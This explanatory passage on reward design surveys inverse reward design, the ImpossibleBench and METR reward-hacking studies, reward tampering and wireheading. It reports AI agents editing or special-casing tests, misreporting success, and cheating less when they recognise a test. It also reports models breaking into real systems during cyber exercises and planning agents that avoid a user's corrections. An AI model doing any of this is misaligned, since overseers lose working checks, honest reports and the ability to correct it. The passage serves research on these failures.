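$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

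The vector φ̃ counts what a robot following the written reward would encounter in M̃, such as squares of dirt and grass, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. The number β represents Alice's skill as a designer. Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written, and P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees her reward.

Suppose Alice writes a reward of +10 for reaching the target, −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. Her map has a dirt path of four squares, with a total reward of 6, and a grass shortcut of three squares, with a total reward of 1. Suppose also that the only other reward she could have written would send the robot over the grass, and let β = 1. If the true penalty for grass is 3 per square, she would write the reward that favors the dirt path with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or 99%.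 If the true penalty is only 1, the shortcut has a total reward of 7, and the probability is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁷), or 27%. Her choice is therefore good evidence that she wants the robot to avoid grass.

The reward she wrote provides no evidence about lava. No route on her map crosses any, so the count for lava is zero for every reward she might have written, and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot keeps its initial uncertainty about that weight. Suppose it considers weights of −20, 0 and +20 equally likely. On a new map, the straight route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses eight squares of dirt.

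| True weight on lava | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −34 | 2 |
| 0, as in the written reward | 6 | 2 |
| +20 | 46 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |
| Worst case | −34 | 2 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the average of the candidate rewards does the same, because averaging discards the uncertainty about which candidate is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward across the candidates, so it takes the detour.

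They also tested a harder version in which the robot received 50 measurements of each square and no label for lava. Their method still helped the robot avoid lava. All the methods did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets, since it could label lava as a target.

The same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. The calculation also needs a model of the environment that Alice had in mind, since the program has to work out what each possible reward would have led to there. That model can describe the robot's actual environment poorly, as long as it matches what she was thinking of when she wrote the reward.

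### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually try to cover more situations by testing one reward in several environments, where a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a different reward for each environment and then combine the results. Each reward θ̃ᵢ counts as evidence about a common true reward θ in its own environment M̃ᵢ:

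$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\, \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)$$

For a household robot, a designer might set the trade-off between speed and distance from a vase in one room, and the distance to keep from a person in another. The rewards may use quite different numbers, because the method requires only that each one leads to good behaviour in its own room.

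In the main studies, people adjusted rewards for a grid world and a robot arm. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing a single reward for all of them, and participants found it easier. In new environments, the combined reward lost 69.8% less value relative to the best possible behaviour. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered, but the two approaches did about equally well when every environment contained most of them.

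In the grid-world study, the researchers showed participants the correct route and asked for a reward that would produce it. The result is therefore about how hard it is to turn a known preference into numbers. The reward value of a feature that appears in none of the environments remains as uncertain as that of the lava.

### A test connected to the real internet

Incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show what can happen when a task designed for one environment is carried out in another. In September 2026, the company published an assessment of four cases in which models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. Its instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a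 malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In July, Anthropic had suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it later concluded that this explanation was too simple. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that the systems were real. In reruns, it usually continued when researchers made that evidence clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. The instructions had not specified which systems were off limits, which would have seemed unnecessary in a sealed simulation.

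## Agents that can read or change the code that scores them

The models in these exercises misjudged what their environment was connected to. If an environment contains the code that scores the agent, the agent can also cause trouble because it knows that environment well.

Language models that are learning to program can often read or change the code that scores them. As Yang and colleagues describe, the reward can depend on whether the model's code passes *unit tests*, short programs that check the output for particular inputs. Because these tests are ordinary files, an agent with a command line may be able to read and even rewrite them, whereas a simulated robot usually has no way to open the function that computes its reward.

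Reading the tests helps an agent do honest work, because they show the expected output. It also lets an agent pass without doing the task. Suppose a function should report whether a year is a leap year, and the tests check 1996, 2000 and 2023. A program that answers yes for 1996 and 2000 and no for every other year passes all three. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

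### Visible and hidden scoring code

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports how often an early version of OpenAI's o3 reward hacked on two collections of programming and AI research tasks. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on the first collection, HCAST, and in about 30% of runs on the second, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, the model eventually cheated in every run.

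On RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring function. METR suggests this made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. But RE-Bench's tasks may also be harder, and the runs used a different *scaffold*, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands.

The search for cheating differed too. On HCAST, another language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. On RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. Reading every run revealed many failed attempts to cheat that the scores had not, so part of the 43-fold difference may come from a closer search. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, it found five cases in total, only two of which were found by both methods. The 43-fold difference is therefore weak evidence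 of how much visibility matters.

o3's cheating did not come from misunderstanding the task. When asked ten times whether one of its plans to cheat fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time. On one task, METR tried adding an instruction not to cheat and, separately, an instruction to solve the problem as intended. The model still planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs with each instruction. It earned no reward in these evaluations, so METR thinks it learned the behaviour in training.

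### Tests that no honest solution can pass

To isolate the effect of access to the scoring code, researchers have to vary it while keeping the tasks the same. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this with tasks that have no honest solution. They took 349 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench and 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version a single test expects a wrong value, and in the other two tests require different results from the same input.

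The agent has instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Because the tests conflict with the specification, an agent can pass only by violating the specification or editing the tests. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents cheat, with no need for a judge. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repair tasks that had one wrong test, but only 2.9% of the short coding problems altered in the same way. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test or interfered with the comparison of results.

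Zhong and colleagues then varied access to the tests on the software repairs:

| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | frequent | high |
| Read only | lower, especially for models that mostly edit tests | high |
| Hidden | close to zero | lower |

In the read-only setting, the scoring program undid any edits to the tests before running them. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from tailoring their code to particular tests.

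The result for hidden tests follows largely from the experiment's design. If a hidden test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5, an agent can hardly pass it except by luck. The experiment therefore shows that hiding the tests prevents successful cheating, but not whether the agents would still have tried to cheat.

Other changes to the set-up also had large effects. These figures are for the version with contradictory tests:

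| Change | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, GPT-5 | short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, GPT-5 | software repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a person, GPT-5 | software repairs | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person, o3 | software repairs | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one, average of all models | software repairs | 33% | 38% |

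The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. The instructions given to o3 on RE-Bench may have had so little effect because they only told it how to behave, without offering another way to finish. But offering an alternative doesn't always work, since the option to call for a person had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

A scaffold with more tools increased cheating on the software repairs, so the scaffold could explain part of the gap between HCAST and RE-Bench. Agents cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because cheating on a large, complicated program also requires understanding it. Difficulty may instead increase cheating on solvable tasks, since an agent that can't find a solution has more reason to look for a shortcut.

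### Results from 2026

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether agents try to cheat when cheating can't succeed. The programming problems were new to the models, and the answers could not leak into the environment. Nearly every model still searched for an answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments where the answers leak. Hiding the answers during a test therefore doesn't remove the habit, but hiding them during training might prevent it.

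Anthropic's models have become less likely to cheat in tests designed to encourage it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When instructed not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found far less cheating on complex tasks by the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models.

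However, a model may behave better because it recognises the test. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in environments with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, adding a sentence saying that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

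Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed scorer in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice calls these results tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. They fit with figures from the system card for the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The card gives little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

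Records of ordinary use avoid part of this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test and then reported that it had finished converting the tests. This rate isn't comparable with the others, because most real tasks have an honest solution and many have no automatic score to exploit.

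### What hiding the scorer costs

Hiding tests lowers the scores of agents that don't cheat, because tests often contain information that the instructions lack. Suppose an agent is told to write a program that prints a date, and the test accepts only "2026-12-05". If the program prints "5 December 2026", the agent has followed the instructions but fails the test. If it could read the test, it would know which format to use.

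An agent also can't report a mistake in a test it can't see. Giving GPT-5 the option to call for a person reduced its cheating so much because it could read the contradictory tests and point them out.

Hiding a flawed score from the agent doesn't correct it either. The tests for 1996, 2000 and 2023 also accept a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, which is wrong for 1900. An agent that hasn't seen the tests can write that program by mistake, and if the tests supply the reward, training reinforces the mistake.

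Repeated scoring can also reveal hidden information. Suppose a task has ten yes-or-no questions and the scorer reports only how many answers are right. An agent can submit a first set of answers, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After ten submissions it can work out the answer key, since the last answer follows from the total. Training gives an agent many more attempts, so hiding the scoring code protects the score less during training than in a single test.

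A common compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide others. A program that passes the visible tests but fails many hidden ones may have been written to fit the visible ones. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a language model that judged each solution was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little to detection beyond it. Zhong and colleagues found that such judges caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software repairs, where agents sometimes gave plausible reasons for code that contradicted the specification.

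METR warns that a model penalised in training on a judge's verdicts may learn to cheat in ways the judge misses, and suggests repairing the scorer whenever the judge finds a flaw. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes detection more reliable by planting shortcuts that a program can recognise. Researchers can then test whether a warning in the instructions also stops a model from taking shortcuts the warning doesn't mention.

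### Tampering with a reward and gaming it

Making the tests read-only stops agents from editing them but not from writing code to fit them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call the first behaviour *tampering* and the second *gaming*. An agent tampers when it improperly influences the process that produces its reward, for example by rewriting the tests. It games the reward when it exploits a mistake in a reward function that stays fixed, as with the program that recognises only 1996 and 2000.

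One model of this problem lets the reward function change over time. Let Θₜ be the reward function's settings at step t, and Θ* the settings the designer intended. In state Sₜ, the agent receives the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ), while the designer wants R(Sₜ; Θ*) to be high. The agent's actions can affect the settings as well as the state, so it may maximise the reward it receives by changing the settings.

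The transition table alone doesn't show which actions count as tampering. It may show that an action changes a stored number, but the designer has to specify that this number is part of the reward function and that the agent isn't supposed to change it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where an agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. The reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and a user corrects it if the agent walks past them. The agent can also step on two squares, one that switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1 and one that does the same for diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

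### Planning with the current reward function

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Schmidhuber in 2007, is for the agent to judge every plan by the reward function it has now. At step k, it maximises the second of these sums instead of the first:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

If the agent considers changing the scorer to give full marks for no work, it predicts the resulting states and scores them with its current scoring function. That function gives nothing for unfinished work, so the agent has no incentive to make the change.

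The method still has to settle what the agent assumes about its own later behaviour. Suppose a robot can collect one item at each of ten steps. Its scorer mistakenly gives 1 for a rock and 0 for a diamond, and a user standing halfway along the route will reverse these values if the robot passes. The robot has three plans:

- **Go straight on.** It collects five rocks, the user corrects the scorer, and it then collects five diamonds.
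- **Avoid the user.** The detour costs one step, so it collects nine rocks.
- **Edit the scorer.** It spends two steps making the scorer pay 2 per rock and reject corrections, then collects eight rocks.

The table shows how three kinds of agent value these plans.

| Plan | Maximises reward received | Uses current reward and expects its behaviour to change | Uses current reward and ignores the change |
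|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | 10 | 5 | **10** |
| Avoid the user | 9 | **9** | 9 |
| Edit the scorer | **16** | 8 | 8 |

The agent that maximises the reward it receives edits the scorer. The second agent evaluates its plans with its current reward, which gives nothing for diamonds. It foresees that if the user corrects the scorer, it will collect diamonds instead of rocks, so it avoids the user. This protects the scorer from tampering, but also from the designer's corrections. The last agent plans as though it would collect rocks to the end, so it doesn't avoid the user, and it collects diamonds once the scorer has been corrected.

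Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusions for their grid. They think the choice between the two versions of current-reward planning depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting people change it.

Their guarantees depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, an agent may want to change it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. For the agent that foresees changes, the reward function must also carry no information about the dynamics. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it just to learn from the user's reaction.

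Planning this way also requires a model that predicts future states and a reward function the agent can apply to those predictions. A language model trained only on its test results does not necessarily plan this way, even if it can read the tests. Training reinforces any behavior that earned reward, including undetected edits to the tests.

The read-only setting in *ImpossibleBench* has a similar effect, but it works by preventing the agent from editing the tests rather than by changing how it plans. Under either measure, the agent could still write code to fit particular tests, and neither corrects a reward function that was wrong from the start.

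An agent could instead treat the user's corrections as evidence of the intended reward, much as inverse reward design treats a written reward. In the grid, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible to learn what to collect. But the designer must specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward, and a mistake there can lead the agent to ignore valid corrections. The agent can also cause harm while seeking more information, for example by forcing the user to answer questions.

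### Rewards computed from a model of the world

An agent can also falsify the reward function's input without changing the function. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The reward function, working as written, counts the diamonds in the image and rewards the agent for them.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses an extreme case that Ring and Orseau had proposed, a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the box would give 1 at every step, and honest work would average 0.8. If the agent thinks the box works with probability P, using it is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most

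$$0.8P + (1-P) = 1 - 0.2P$$

The second term allows for honest work earning the maximum if the box doesn't work. Once P exceeds about 0.83, the agent prefers the box. Exploration makes this preference more likely, because an agent that tests a working box becomes more certain that it works.

Hibbard proposes that the agent should score what it believes about the world instead of the signal it receives. From its history h of actions and observations, the agent first infers a model q of the environment. It then averages the utility of the hidden histories z that could have produced h:

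$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens, its model includes that action and predicts that the image will show a diamond whether or not one is there. The image is then no evidence of a real diamond, so the agent's estimate of the number of real diamonds doesn't rise.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and earns utility by guessing the third correctly. The variables follow a repeating pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. The agent could replace its observations with false ones, but it would then miss any break in the pattern. By a rough calculation, after 100 steps of false observations it would guess correctly only about two times in three, so it has a reason to keep its observations accurate.

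This incentive depends on what the utility function measures. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a utility function can depend on the state of the world and still favour delusion. If it assigns high utility to the state "the reward signal reads 1", an agent with a perfect model of the world will still interfere with the signal.

The designer therefore has to identify the right quantity in the model, and Hibbard notes that this depends on what the designer knows about the environment. If the designer knows it fully, as in chess, they can write the utility function directly in terms of the model's variables. If they know nothing about it, a model-based utility function is impossible because they have nothing to refer to. Most real tasks fall in between. For example, the designer may know that the world contains people and diamonds, but the agent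 has yet to learn the model that will represent them.

In such cases, the designer has to write a description and hope that it matches something in the learned model. In the example with three variables, the description "the variable that the agent doesn't observe" works because there is exactly one such variable. If there were two, the description would be ambiguous, and if there were none, there would be nothing to score. Hibbard also considers the goal "John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent to recognise both the person and his health in its model.

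Unlike a physics simulator, a neural network trained to predict images has no labelled variables. A designer could train a second network to read the number of diamonds from the first network's internal state, but the agent might then exploit the second network's mistakes, as it might with a learned success detector. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with no reason to tamper with its model can still game the reward in this way.

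Further training can also change how the model represents the world. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour with the second, even though the environment hasn't changed. Keeping the model fixed would avoid this but would also preserve its mistakes, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that these become mistakes in the utility function. The book recommends updating the model and the utility function as the agent gains experience, so after each update the designer needs a way to find the quantity the reward is meant to measure.
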